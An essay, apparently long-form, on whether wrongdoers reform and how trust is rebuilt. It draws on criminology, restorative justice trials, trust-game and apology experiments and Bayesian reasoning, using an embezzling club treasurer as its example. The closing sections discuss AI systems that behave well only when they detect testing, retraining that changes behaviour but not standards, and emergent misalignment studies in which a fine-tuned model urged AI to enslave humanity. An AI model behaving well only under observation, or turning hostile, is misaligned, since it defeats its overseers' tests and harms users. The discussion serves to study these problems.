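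How far the treasurer's ignorance excuses her depends on why she is ignorant. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that much of what looks like innocent moral ignorance is "affected ignorance", where people choose not to know something they could easily find out. *Culture and Responsibility* replies that most ancient Greeks weren't choosing to be ignorant about slavery, because an oppressive practice can hide the evidence against itself. Aristotle, who thought that some people were slaves by nature, would never have worked beside slaves and probably knew few of them well, so he had little chance of noticing his mistake.

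Reproaching people who couldn't have known better can seem unfair, and Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, notes that insisting they are blameworthy seems callous. The members can avoid some of this unfairness by telling the treasurer firmly that the practice is wrong, without accusing her of having known that. Even so, she may fairly ask why they never said this to her three predecessors. If she feels singled out, she may spend the meeting defending herself and learn only that the members have turned against her. They could make this less likely by admitting that they tolerated the practice for years, since their standards needed correcting too.

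### Whether reform needs help from outside

The circle would make reform impossible only if all of the treasurer's feelings, experiences and other judgments supported her mistaken standard, which is rarely true of anyone. She thinks she may borrow from the account, but she would also be angry about the car and upset to learn about the boy, and either reaction could lead her to reject the standard.

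She almost certainly needs some new experience or comparison to change her mind, since she had no reason to change it while everything seemed to be going well. The children who gave up meat show that she may not need another person to press the point. But she gains money from her standard, she does the accounts alone, and her predecessors did the same, so she can go for years without meeting any evidence against it. Left to herself, she would probably go on borrowing. Ramos-Umaña's reading of Aristotle is right to this extent, and the members therefore have a good reason to speak up even if they expect her to dismiss them at first.

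They can bring her to the meeting, arrange for her to hear what the boy lost and stop her from borrowing in the meantime, but she still has to see for herself that the money wasn't hers to use. If she only takes their word for it, she may go back to borrowing as soon as she joins a club whose members tell her it is fine.

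## Whether people who have done serious wrong change

The entitled treasurer could correct her standard after talking with a friend or meeting the boy she harmed. But £600 is a fairly small sum, and there are no statistics on club treasurers. Criminologists have studied people who committed burglaries, robberies and assaults. They call the process of stopping and not starting again desistance. Most of their data come from police and court records, which give some idea of whether a person has stopped offending, but not of whether he has changed his mind about what he may do to other people. He may not have needed to, since many offenders, like the knowing treasurer, presumably knew all along that they were doing wrong.

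### What happens after people leave prison

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism and Reentry*, the latest large official follow-up in the United States covers about 400,000 people who left state prisons in 34 states in 2012. LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021) reports that police arrested 62 per cent of them within three years and 71 per cent within five. In the 21 states with data on returns to prison, 46 per cent went back within five years for a new offence or for breaking the terms of their release.

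These figures are discouraging, but arrests are a crude measure of whether someone has changed. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and they miss many crimes, so a man with no new arrests may only have become more careful. A former burglar who gets into one fight in five years also counts the same as one who burgles houses every week. People who keep returning to prison are overrepresented among those released in any particular year, because a man who goes to prison five times has five chances to be included.

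The results of a longer follow-up are more mixed. Antenangeli and Durose (2021), in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008*, found that police arrested 82 per cent of the group at least once in ten years. The share arrested each year fell from 43 per cent in the first year to 22 per cent in the tenth. Some were back in prison by the tenth year and had less opportunity to offend, so the fall somewhat exaggerates how many had stopped. The journalist Matt Clarke, in *Justice Department Releases Ten-Year Recidivism Study*, reports that 62 per cent returned to prison at some point.

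Age also makes a large difference. Police later arrested only 26 per cent of those released in 2012 at 65 or older, according to Courthouse News. Some of them may have come to regret their crimes, but others may just have become physically less able to commit more.

### How long a clean record has to last

An employer usually wants to know about someone who has already stayed out of trouble for a while. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) estimated how long a person must stay out of trouble before an old arrest is of little use in predicting a new one. They used the records of people first arrested in New York State in 1980.

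Their method depends on the hazard rate, the chance that someone with no new arrest so far will be arrested in a given year. Suppose police arrest 200 of 1,000 people in the first year and 80 of the remaining 800 in the second. The hazard rate is 20 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second.

In their summary for the National Institute of Justice, Blumstein and Nakamura compare this rate with the rate for other people of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, the rate fell to that of the general population after 7.7 years if the arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. The general population includes people with criminal records, so they also made a stricter comparison with people who had never been arrested. The rate approached that group's too, but an employer would have to decide how close is close enough. These estimates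 concern first arrests and can't simply be applied to people with long records who are leaving prison.

A falling hazard rate also doesn't show that anybody changed. If half of a group have a 30 per cent chance of arrest each year, the other half have a 2 per cent chance, and these chances never change, police will arrest 16 per cent of the group in the first year. By the sixth year, most of the high-risk people have already been arrested and are no longer counted, so the rate for those who remain is about 6 per cent. Employers can still rely on a clean record to help identify low-risk people, but those people may have been low-risk all along rather than reformed.

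This kind of sorting can't explain the fall in the ten-year follow-up, because Antenangeli and Durose's yearly figures include the people with earlier arrests. Some of those people must have been offending less, getting caught less or spending the year in prison.

### How people who stopped tell their stories

Interviews show more of what offenders think about their own conduct. For his book *Making Good* (2001), the criminologist Shadd Maruna interviewed former prisoners in Liverpool. He compared people who had been going straight for at least a year with people who admitted they were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. Maruna, Porter and Carvalho (2004), in *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice*, report that the two groups had similar backgrounds. Most people in both had left school at 16 without qualifications. They were typically about 30 and had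 spent around three years in prison.

Maruna asked each of them to tell their life story as if writing an autobiography. Two graduate students then coded parts of the transcripts without identifying information about the speakers.

Those who were still offending mostly felt they had no choice. One 28-year-old man said he would never get "a straight, decent job" and so would have to go back to crime. The groups differed most when asked where they saw themselves in five or ten years. The question made little sense to many of the active offenders, and a surprising number said that one of their aims in life was to win the lottery. Maruna calls this kind of story the "condemnation script", according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of *Making Good*.

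The people who had stopped committing crimes told life stories that followed what he called a "redemption script". They admitted their crimes but said that the person who committed them wasn't "the real me". They wanted to put their past to use, often by warning younger people. One man had told his brother's children not to waste their lives as he and their father had. Many also described giving up crime as an act of rebellion, because they thought the system expected them to fail.

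These stories fit awkwardly with the advice to make amends. Smith wants a wrongdoer to accept blame personally, and "it wasn't the real me" sounds like a way of passing it to somebody else. Maruna and colleagues point out that counsellors usually learn to challenge such excuses, but suggest that some may be harmless. This seems plausible for the knowing treasurer, since believing that she is really an honest person could help her behave like one. The excuse would be riskier for the entitled treasurer, because if she decides that she was honest all along, she may never notice that her idea of honesty was wrong.

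Maruna's interviews can't show that telling a redemption story helped anyone stop offending. The people he spoke to had already been going straight for a year or more, which could itself have made them feel in control of their future. Likewise, a heroin habit could make someone feel doomed. To test which came first, researchers would have to record people's stories while they were still offending and then see who stopped. Even then, a new job or partner might have changed both the story and the behaviour. Maruna and colleagues also say that most of the former prisoners they met belonged to neither group and were drifting between the two.

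People may also learn which story their listeners want. In *Making Good To Making Space*, Screeche-Powell (2026) examines how telling a story of redemption became the main way for people with experience of prison to be taken seriously. If charities and parole boards prefer to hear about redemption, people have a reason to tell that story whether or not it is true of them. The interviews are therefore evidence of how people describe their standards, which arrest records can't provide, but not of whether they live by them.

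### Whether making amends reduces reoffending

Walker's account of amends is mainly about what victims and communities need, and it could be right even if apologizing did nothing to improve the wrongdoer. But anyone who takes amends as a sign that the wrongdoer will behave better would want to know whether he does. The best evidence comes from trials of restorative justice conferences, in which a trained facilitator brings the offender and the victim together with their families or friends. The offender describes what he did, the others describe the harm, and together they agree on what he should do to repair it.

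*Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined ten randomised trials from Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. The trials involved 1,880 offenders who had accepted responsibility for their crimes. Offenders and victims all agreed to meet before anyone knew which of them would get a conference, so the offenders in both the conference and comparison groups were willing to face their victims. The trials therefore tested the effect of offering a meeting to willing offenders, and we can't learn from them what would happen to someone who refused.

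Over the next two years, the offenders assigned to conferences had fewer new convictions, or fewer arrests in the one trial that counted those. In *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?*, Sherman, Strang and colleagues (2014) estimated the average difference at 0.155 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25). This means roughly that if we picked one offender at random from each group, there would be about a 54 per cent chance that the one assigned to a conference had done better, compared with 50 per cent if conferences had no effect.

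The effect is small, but it was in the same direction in nine of the ten trials. The exception was a trial with young people in Canberra who had committed property crimes. Sherman and colleagues report that many Aboriginal offenders took part in it and that their offending rose sharply after assignment to a conference, so these meetings can evidently do serious harm to some people.

A later trial found a much larger effect. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, studied 143 people aged 13 to 17 in San Francisco who faced felony charges for offences such as burglary and assault. The district attorney's office randomly assigned 99 of them to a programme called Make-it-Right and prosecuted the other 44 as usual. Before the conference, each participant had to write a letter of apology saying what they would do differently and how they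 could make amends. At the conference, they read it aloud to the victim, or to a stand-in if the victim didn't want to attend.

Within six months, police had rearrested 43 per cent of the people the office prosecuted. The rate was 19 percentage points lower among the people it assigned to the programme, including those who never enrolled. After four years, the difference was 27 points. The trial was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the six-month result is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 2 to 35 points.

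It is also unclear how much the apology contributed. Those who completed the programme escaped prosecution and met a caseworker every week while they carried out the agreement. Shem-Tov and colleagues say their trial can't separate the effect of the conference from that of these other benefits.

The same problem affects much of the research on young offenders. In *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people*, Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 independent evaluations and estimated that reoffending fell by 12 per cent among those assigned to restorative justice and by 15 per cent among those who received it. But they judged the evidence generally weak, and most of the evaluations compared young people whom the authorities had kept out of court with others who went through court. *Expansion of restorative pilot across England and Wales*, a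 government announcement from May 2026, describes a new randomised trial that may provide better evidence.

None of these trials measured whether offenders corrected their standards. Sherman and colleagues mention a prolific burglar named Woolf, who had nightmares and racing thoughts for years after two of his victims vented their anger at him in a long conference. Someone who gave up burglary after such a meeting might have understood for the first time what it does to people, or he might dread another meeting, and his record would be equally clean in either case.

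### Whether being trusted makes people trustworthy

Some laboratory experiments have directly tested McGeer and Pettit's claim that people respond to trust by becoming more reliable. In the trust game, one player receives, say, $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the stranger decides how much to give back. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran the game in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), first players sent about half their money on average and got back slightly less than they had sent.

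A stranger who returns money may simply be generous, so returning it doesn't show that being trusted made a difference. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, therefore asked people who had been trusted how confident they thought the other player was in them. Those who thought the other player was more confident were more likely to repay the trust. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a generous person who expects to repay trust might suppose that everyone else expects it of him too.

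In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues told players what their partners actually expected of them, and found almost no relation between these expectations and how generously the players behaved. This seriously challenges the idea that people live up to whatever others expect of them. It is less of a problem for therapeutic trust. The players only received a prediction from an experimenter, whereas a parent who says "We're counting on you" is also telling her daughter what she ought to do, and the daughter cares what her parents think of her. The experiment was also a single game between strangers who had never wronged each other, so it can't show whether months of trust would make someone more honest.

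Criminologists have studied the effects of officially labeling someone a criminal, which is the opposite of trusting them. In Florida, judges can withhold a formal conviction from people who are guilty of a felony but receive probation. Those people keep their civil rights and can lawfully say they have no felony conviction. Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *The Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, used records for 95,919 men and women to compare people who were formally convicted with people whose conviction was withheld. Those who were formally convicted were more likely to be convicted of a new crime within two years.

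Judges don't assign the label at random, though. They may spare people who seem likely to do well, based partly on things that never appear in the records. Shem-Tov and colleagues cite two studies that partly avoid this problem. One used the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges in San Francisco, and the other used policy changes that affected otherwise similar defendants. Both found that keeping people out of the ordinary criminal process reduced reoffending.

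These results give the authorities a good reason not to label people as criminals when they can avoid it. They are weaker evidence that trust makes people trustworthy, because someone without a felony conviction can also get a job more easily. If the club agreed not to tell the treasurer's next employer about the £600, she might stay out of trouble because she had a salary, even if no one there had decided to trust her.

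### Whether any punishment should be final

Even if only some people change, the possibility may matter to how we punish them. In *The Irrationality of Natural Life Sentences*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2016) argues against sentencing people to die in prison with no chance of review. In a later paper, *Punishment and Transformation*, she argues that punishment should take account of the relevant evidence available at the time. That evidence includes what the prisoner thinks and feels now, since courts and parole boards already consider remorse. She adds that people can change profoundly, and that a sentence nobody can revise cannot take account of any later evidence that they have. She concludes that such a sentence is irrational.

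She asks why, if two defendants with very different attitudes to the same crime can deserve different punishments, one man can't deserve different punishments at 19 and at 49. She doesn't claim that only his attitudes matter. A murderer who took a pill that filled him with remorse could still deserve prison, because retribution and deterrence may count too. A review also doesn't have to end in release. Norway sentenced Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people, to 21 years, but it can extend his detention by five years at a time if he is still dangerous.

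Lackey supports her claim about change partly with the fact that people over 60 commit only 1 per cent of serious crime. But some of them may still want to commit such crimes and no longer have the strength. Her argument doesn't need this evidence, because it requires only that some prisoners come to see their crimes differently and that a judge can't tell in advance which ones will.

Amber Rose Carlson (2017), in *Trauma, Transformation and the Rationality of Desire*, objects to Lackey's argument from the point of view of victims. Carlson describes being raped over three years in her teens, and says that only a death sentence or a natural life sentence for the man who did it would satisfy her. She grants that people change and that nobody knows the future, but whether he changes matters very little to her because she wants retribution for the damage he did. She worries that Lackey's argument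 implies that victims like her are irrational.

Carlson objects to the step about the prisoner's present state of mind. If what someone deserves depends only on what he did, as Clarke thinks blameworthiness does, then his later remorse is not evidence of what he deserves, and a judge can rationally disregard it. Lackey can point out that courts do consider remorse, but a retributivist may think they shouldn't.

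Lackey has a better reply, which is that countries disagree widely about how much punishment a crime deserves, and their views have changed a great deal, so a judge should doubt that today's answer is final. This would be a reason to allow a review even if the prisoner never changed. Lichtenberg, in *Against Life Without Parole*, adds that only retributivism could plausibly justify such sentences, and that it doesn't require them.

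Carlson can still want a permanent punishment without being irrational, since her wish doesn't depend on predicting what the man will be like in thirty years. But a legal system can respect her wish without acting on it, and review his sentence without making her attend the hearing.

Some of Carlson's listeners doubted that criminals change in ways that should affect their sentences. Arrest figures can't show whether a particular prisoner has changed in that way. The people reviewing his sentence would need to know what he now thinks of his crime, and after thirty years in prison he will have had few chances to show how he would treat people outside.

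## What restores trust, and what counts as evidence of reform

A parole board must judge a prisoner by what he says and how he behaves under guard. Members of a club are in a similar position if their treasurer asks for the bank card back after a good apology and ten months of supervised bookkeeping. Psychologists have tested which words and actions make people trust someone again. Their experiments measure whether trust returns, not whether the wrongdoer deserves it. In most of them the wrongdoer could not have reformed, because the experimenters scripted his behaviour in advance.

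### Promises, apologies and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of the trust game with a partner they thought was the same person throughout. In this version, the player either kept $6 or passed it to the partner, who then received $18 and could return some of it. The partner didn't exist. The researchers had scripted him to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round, and they told players what he had decided even when the players kept their money.

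Half the players also received notes before the first two rounds with the false claim that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some players received a promise that he would return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

Among players who had not been lied to, the promise raised the share who passed their money in round three by 58 percentage points. The effect shrank to 35 points in round four and 15 in round five, as players who had received no promise also saw their partner returning money. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that it would eventually have vanished. The share was only 6 points higher with the apology, which began "I really screwed up", and that difference could easily be due to chance.

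The lies did lasting damage. Among players who were lied to and then received no promise or apology, the share who would pass their money in the long run was an estimated 37 percentage points lower than among players who received no messages. The partner had returned the same amounts to both groups. Lies also cancelled most of the promise's early benefit.

So the partner's conduct restored most of the trust, and the promise mainly made people willing to give him a chance sooner. But the promise also improved their opinion of him. At the end, players rated him from 1 to 7 on trust, integrity, honesty and reliability. Those who had received only the promise gave him 4.8 on average, and those who had received no messages gave him 3.5, although by then the two groups were passing money about equally often and so relied on him to a similar degree. This makes sense if trust is more than reliance,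 because a partner who keeps his word has met a commitment, whereas returning $9 without having promised to may just have been convenient.

Players also passed their money less often in the round that the experimenters had announced as the last. They seem to have suspected that the partner had behaved well only to keep receiving money.

The apology in this experiment came from a stranger, explained nothing and offered no repayment, so the result doesn't show that apologies are useless. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance helped restore cooperation. The later experiment also made recovery unusually easy, because participants could see what their partner would have done even when they withheld trust. A club that takes away its treasurer's bank card can't see what she would have done with it.

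### Admitting a mistake and admitting dishonesty

The effect of an apology depends partly on what it admits. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of an accountant at a job interview. The recruiter mentions a report that she filed a tax return understating a client's gains, in one version because she misunderstood the tax rules and in the other on purpose. She either takes responsibility, apologizes and says it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

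The students rated her integrity from 1 to 7. When the report was about ignorance, her rating averaged 5.3 after an apology and 4.3 after a denial. When it was about dishonesty, her rating averaged 2.7 after an apology and 4.4 after a denial. Fuoli reports that later experiments also found denial more effective than apology when people suspect that someone deliberately abused their trust.

Kim and colleagues explain this by a difference in how people judge skill and honesty. Someone who hits one home run has shown that he can do it, even if he often strikes out afterwards. But someone who embezzles once has shown that he is willing to embezzle, and his honest days count for little against that, since dishonest people also behave honestly when it benefits them or when somebody is watching. By apologizing for dishonesty, the accountant confirms that she was dishonest, and people give little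 weight to her promise to change.

In a second study, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. When it found her guilty of deliberate dishonesty, students rated her integrity at 2.7 if she had denied it and 2.6 if she had apologized. They were less willing to hire her if she had lied (2.8 against 4.1), but on most measures the lie made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honest admissions more. The lies in the trust game did much more harm, perhaps because the players thought they had lost real money by believing them.

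An apology will probably help the entitled treasurer if the members think she misunderstood the rules, but it may make things worse if they think she was dishonest. The tax return was the same in both versions of the video, so much depended on how the recruiter described it. The knowing treasurer therefore has a motive to present herself as the entitled one.

### Believing that people can change

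Trust also depends on whether the injured person believes people can change. Michael Haselhuhn, Maurice Schweitzer and Alison Wood had volunteers read an essay arguing either that moral character can change or that it can't. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, the volunteers then played a similar $6 game, in which a computer posing as a partner kept the money several times, apologized and promised to do better. Those who had read that people can change were much more likely to trust the partner again. Their paper, *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, concludes that one short message was enough to produce either belief.

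The essays contained no information about the partner, so the same apology and record led to different amounts of trust depending on which essay people had read. This isn't necessarily irrational, because if nobody ever changes, a cheat who starts behaving well must have some other reason. But a belief that matters this much should rest on something better than an essay read minutes earlier, such as evidence on how many offenders stop offending.

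People who believe in change can also judge wrongdoing more harshly. In *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist after Deception*, people who thought that negotiating ability can improve lowered their opinion of a negotiator's integrity after learning he had deceived them, while people who thought it was fixed did not. Perhaps those who think we can choose how to negotiate also hold us more responsible for choosing to lie.

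### Robots that keep making mistakes

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested the same remedies with a robot in a simulated warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and a person checked each serial number. When it brought a wrong box, the robot apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to improve. Among 240 participants, none of these responses fully restored the robot's reputation after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023).

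*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) reports that denials worked worst. This fits what Kim and colleagues found about people, since a robot that fetches the wrong box looks incompetent rather than dishonest. Esterwood adds that the study measured only once how trustworthy people found the robot, so it can't show when each response stopped working. In another of his studies, which measured trust after every mistake, the responses made a significant difference only after the second mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests a further problem, which is that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

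Robert suggests that people may not be able to fully trust a robot again after three mistakes. A robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong isn't very good at fetching boxes, so people who stopped trusting it drew a sensible conclusion, and an apology that fully restored their trust would have misled them. Esterwood worries about robots that have really improved but never get the chance to show it. He advises making sure that a robot has mastered its task before it tries to regain anyone's trust.

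*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that a robot's apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that trust falls further when the robot breaks a promise than when it had offered a simpler response. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also warns that promises may backfire when failures repeat, and reports that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses. A developer who isn't sure that a fault is gone would therefore do better to have the robot explain the fault than promise improvement.

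People's beliefs about whether change is possible also affect their trust in machines. In *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not*, 150 people made 40 decisions in a stock-market game with recommendations from an AI adviser. The adviser's errors damaged trust less among people whom the researchers had led to think that AI can improve. Errors also did less damage when the adviser's apology attributed them to outside causes rather than to the adviser. The effect of the apology is worrying because a company could protect its product's reputation by having it blame the market, even when the market was not at fault.

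*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies published between 2020 and 2023 and lists twelve components of an apology. Its example is a café server who spills coffee on a customer's book because he was looking at his phone. Most of the components are things he might say, such as that he was careless, feels awful and will keep his phone away. The last, "demonstration", is actually putting the phone away and replacing the book. A chatbot can produce the sentences instantly, whether or not it can apologize in the full sense, but demonstration requires some lasting change.

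Harland and colleagues also warn against too much trust, which can lead people to rely on a system where it isn't safe to. They think an apology can help prevent this if it covers what the system understood, what it got wrong and what it can't do. By this standard, a good apology from a medical chatbot might rightly leave a patient trusting it less about drug doses.

### How much a clean record shows

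To find out whether someone deserves trust, we have to compare how likely her behaviour would be if she had reformed with how likely it would be if she hadn't. Suppose the members think there is an even chance that their treasurer has reformed. A reformed treasurer would take money at 2 per cent of opportunities, and an unreformed one at 20 per cent. Their treasurer then has ten opportunities and takes nothing.

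A reformed treasurer would get through all ten with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. For an unreformed treasurer the figure is 0.80 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11. Since the members started at even odds, the rule for updating beliefs known as Bayes' theorem gives:

chance that she has reformed = 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.11) ≈ 88 per cent

Suppose another officer checked every payment, and the treasurer knew it. An unreformed treasurer who expects to be caught might lapse only 3 per cent of the time, so her chance of ten clean occasions would be about 0.74. The probability that the treasurer has reformed is then 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.74), or about 53 per cent. The members have seen ten clean occasions in both cases, but they have learned almost nothing from the supervised ones, because an unreformed treasurer would probably have behaved well too.

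Waiting longer under supervision doesn't help much. The members would need nearly 200 supervised occasions to gain as much confidence as they would from ten unsupervised ones, which would take more than sixteen years at one occasion a month.

The calculation also partly supports the people in Kim and colleagues' study. With the unsupervised figures, a reformed treasurer is a tenth as likely to lapse on any occasion as an unreformed one, so a single theft divides the odds that she has reformed by ten. One clean occasion multiplies them by only about 1.2, so she would need more than eleven to make up for the theft. It is therefore reasonable to give one dishonest act more weight than one honest act, although enough honest acts can outweigh it.

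The members' conclusions also depend on how likely they thought reform was to begin with. Someone who had just read that character never changes might start by putting the chance at 10 per cent instead of 50. After the same ten unsupervised occasions, he would put it at about 46 per cent. So he and a more hopeful member could vote differently even if they agreed about everything the treasurer has done.

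All these figures are invented, and real people don't lapse at a steady rate. The knowing treasurer took the £600 because her car had broken down. If the car has run without trouble for ten months, she may not have faced that temptation again, and her record is weak evidence that she would resist it. The members should count the times she was short of money and had the chance to borrow, not the months. If that happened only once, the chance that she has reformed is about 55 per cent.

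### Cheap words and costly amends

By the same reasoning, an apology is usually weak evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of reformed treasurers would apologize, and so would 80 per cent of unreformed ones, because apologizing is easy and might get them the card back. An apology then raises the chance that a treasurer has reformed from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. A refusal to apologize would be stronger evidence, because it would lower that chance to about 33 per cent.

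Amends are better evidence of reform when an unreformed person would be much less willing to make them. Suppose the treasurer gives up her Saturdays for a season to drive the junior team to competitions. If 60 per cent of reformed treasurers would do this but only 15 per cent of unreformed ones, her doing it raises the chance that she has reformed from 50 to 80 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on this difference, not on the size of the sacrifice itself. Repaying £600 is easy for a rich treasurer, whatever she thinks of the theft, while a poor one may be completely reformed and unable to pay. The members would learn more by asking how hard it was for their own treasurer to make the amends.

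Even amends that take money and time can be poor evidence of reform if the reward for making them is large enough. A fraudster who expected to get control of £50,000 would willingly spend £600 and a few Saturdays on amends. If the club published a list of what disgraced officers must do to return, people would follow the list, and the members would learn only who wanted to return. Amends are the strongest evidence when they can't bring the person any advantage. If the members tell a former treasurer that she will never hold the post again, and she goes on driving the juniors to competitions, it is hard to believe that she was doing it to regain access to the club's money.

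An early confession can also hurt the reputation of the person who makes it. If the treasurer admits to a second withdrawal that nobody had noticed, the experiments suggest that many members will think worse of her than if she had denied everything. But an unreformed treasurer would probably have kept quiet, so her confession is a reason to trust her more from now on. The members have to weigh that against the theft she revealed. If they consider only the theft, they will also teach the next treasurer not to confess.

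### What people do when nobody is watching

The treasurer's behaviour when she thinks nobody will check is even better evidence, but the members seldom see it. Sometimes they find out by luck, as when an old bank statement turns up for an account she managed alone, or a shopkeeper mentions that she once returned £20 he had overpaid her.

The members could also test her, for example by leaving an extra £20 in the cash tin. This might be informative, but they would be deceiving someone they expect to be honest with them. If she found out later, she might reasonably wonder whether they had ever meant to trust her. And if she suspected a test at the time, her honesty would be no better evidence than honesty under supervision.

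A more honest method is to tell her that someone will check one month in the year, without telling her which. This would deter an unreformed treasurer somewhat, but less than constant checking would. If an unreformed treasurer would still lapse 10 per cent of the time, ten clean occasions would raise the chance of reform to about 70 per cent, between the other two figures.

### Who pays for the evidence

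The members learn most about whether the treasurer has changed by giving her a real opportunity to steal, but somebody may lose money if she does. With the figures above, and starting from even odds, the chance that she takes money at least once in ten occasions is about 22 per cent with supervision and about 54 per cent without it. Removing supervision therefore more than doubles the risk, and the loss may fall on the junior member, who has already missed one competition.

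He could reasonably prefer that the club keep checking every payment forever. His grant would be fairly safe, but the members would never learn much about the treasurer. If she has reformed, she would have no way to show it, and people would go on doubting her because of their own precautions. This is hard on her, but it doesn't give her a right to have him bear the risk.

Smaller sums limit the harm from a theft, but they are also less tempting, so not stealing them is weaker evidence of reform. If an unreformed treasurer would steal from a £50 refreshment fund only 5 per cent of the time, handling the fund ten times without stealing would raise the chance that the treasurer had reformed to just 58 per cent. The members could learn more by entrusting the treasurer with a larger sum, provided they had agreed to replace any missing grant so that the boy didn't bear the loss.

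Such an arrangement is impossible where the harm would be irreparable, as with the babysitter who has hit children. He may have changed completely and never be able to prove it. Others can still be accurate about their reasons by saying that they don't know whether he has changed and can't safely find out, rather than saying that he hasn't.

A developer can test an AI system on thousands of simulated tasks in which a lapse harms nobody, but the results are good evidence of reform only if the system behaves in the simulation as it would outside. If it can tell the two apart, it may behave well only because it is being tested, as a person might when making a payment under supervision. If an unreformed system lapses no more often under test than a reformed one would, even ten thousand clean results don't change the probability that the system has reformed.

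## Whether retraining changes an AI model's standards or only its behaviour

When an AI model misbehaves in tests, its developer usually trains it further and runs the tests again. Better results show that the model behaves better in those tests, but it may have learned something narrower than its developer intended. Similarly, a treasurer who has stopped borrowing a club's cash may still take its van at weekends.

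### How training alters a model

A language model's weights determine what text it produces in response to what it has read. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, in small steps. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. A program then calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

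new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and it is impossible to tell from a single weight what the model will do.

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a hateful passage as readily as a recipe, so companies train it further. In the usual method, described in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025), the model first learns from examples of good responses to instructions. People then compare several of its answers to a request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Retraining a model that has misbehaved generally means more of the same training, with new examples or scores.

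Training scores don't show which rule a model has learned. Suppose the club's payments program once paid the hall deposit out of the junior member's travel grant. Its developer then trains it on a thousand examples in which it loses points for spending from that grant. The program might learn never to pay anything out of the travel grant, or it might learn not to spend money set aside for somebody else. Either rule would earn full marks, because the two differ only in cases that the examples left out.

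A program that had learned the second rule should also leave alone the money members collected for a hospice. It should follow the rule when a bill is overdue and an officer is pressing for payment, which is close to what Fleig-Goldstein tests by changing a system's limits. It should behave the same whether or not it predicts that anyone will check. If it breaks the rule, it should accurately report what it did.

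Failing one of these tests wouldn't prove that the program lacked the standard. The knowing treasurer had the right standard even when she gave way under pressure and then hid the withdrawal. But a program that passed all of them would be hard to describe as having only a habit.

### How far a lesson spreads

Training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the kind of task in the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and in some of them it recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o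 gave no such answers to these questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become hostile. The code was equally flawed in both sets of examples, but only the first set showed the assistant inserting flaws without telling the user. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant as well as from the code.

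Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how badly a model would misbehave on a given question from its internal activity on that question before the training. This suggests that the training builds on tendencies the model already has. In one experiment, they also varied the training schedule to find a version that learned the narrow task equally well with less general damage, but found no strong example.

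In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore its good behaviour, even on questions that the examples didn't cover.

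This is encouraging for anyone who has to repair a model, but the retraining may only have switched the model from one character to another, among the many it learned to imitate in pre-training. The experiment didn't require the model to work out why hiding flaws in people's code was wrong. We would hesitate to rely on a person who could go from honest to malicious and back after a few hours of coaching, even while she was honest.

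### Teaching a model the reasons

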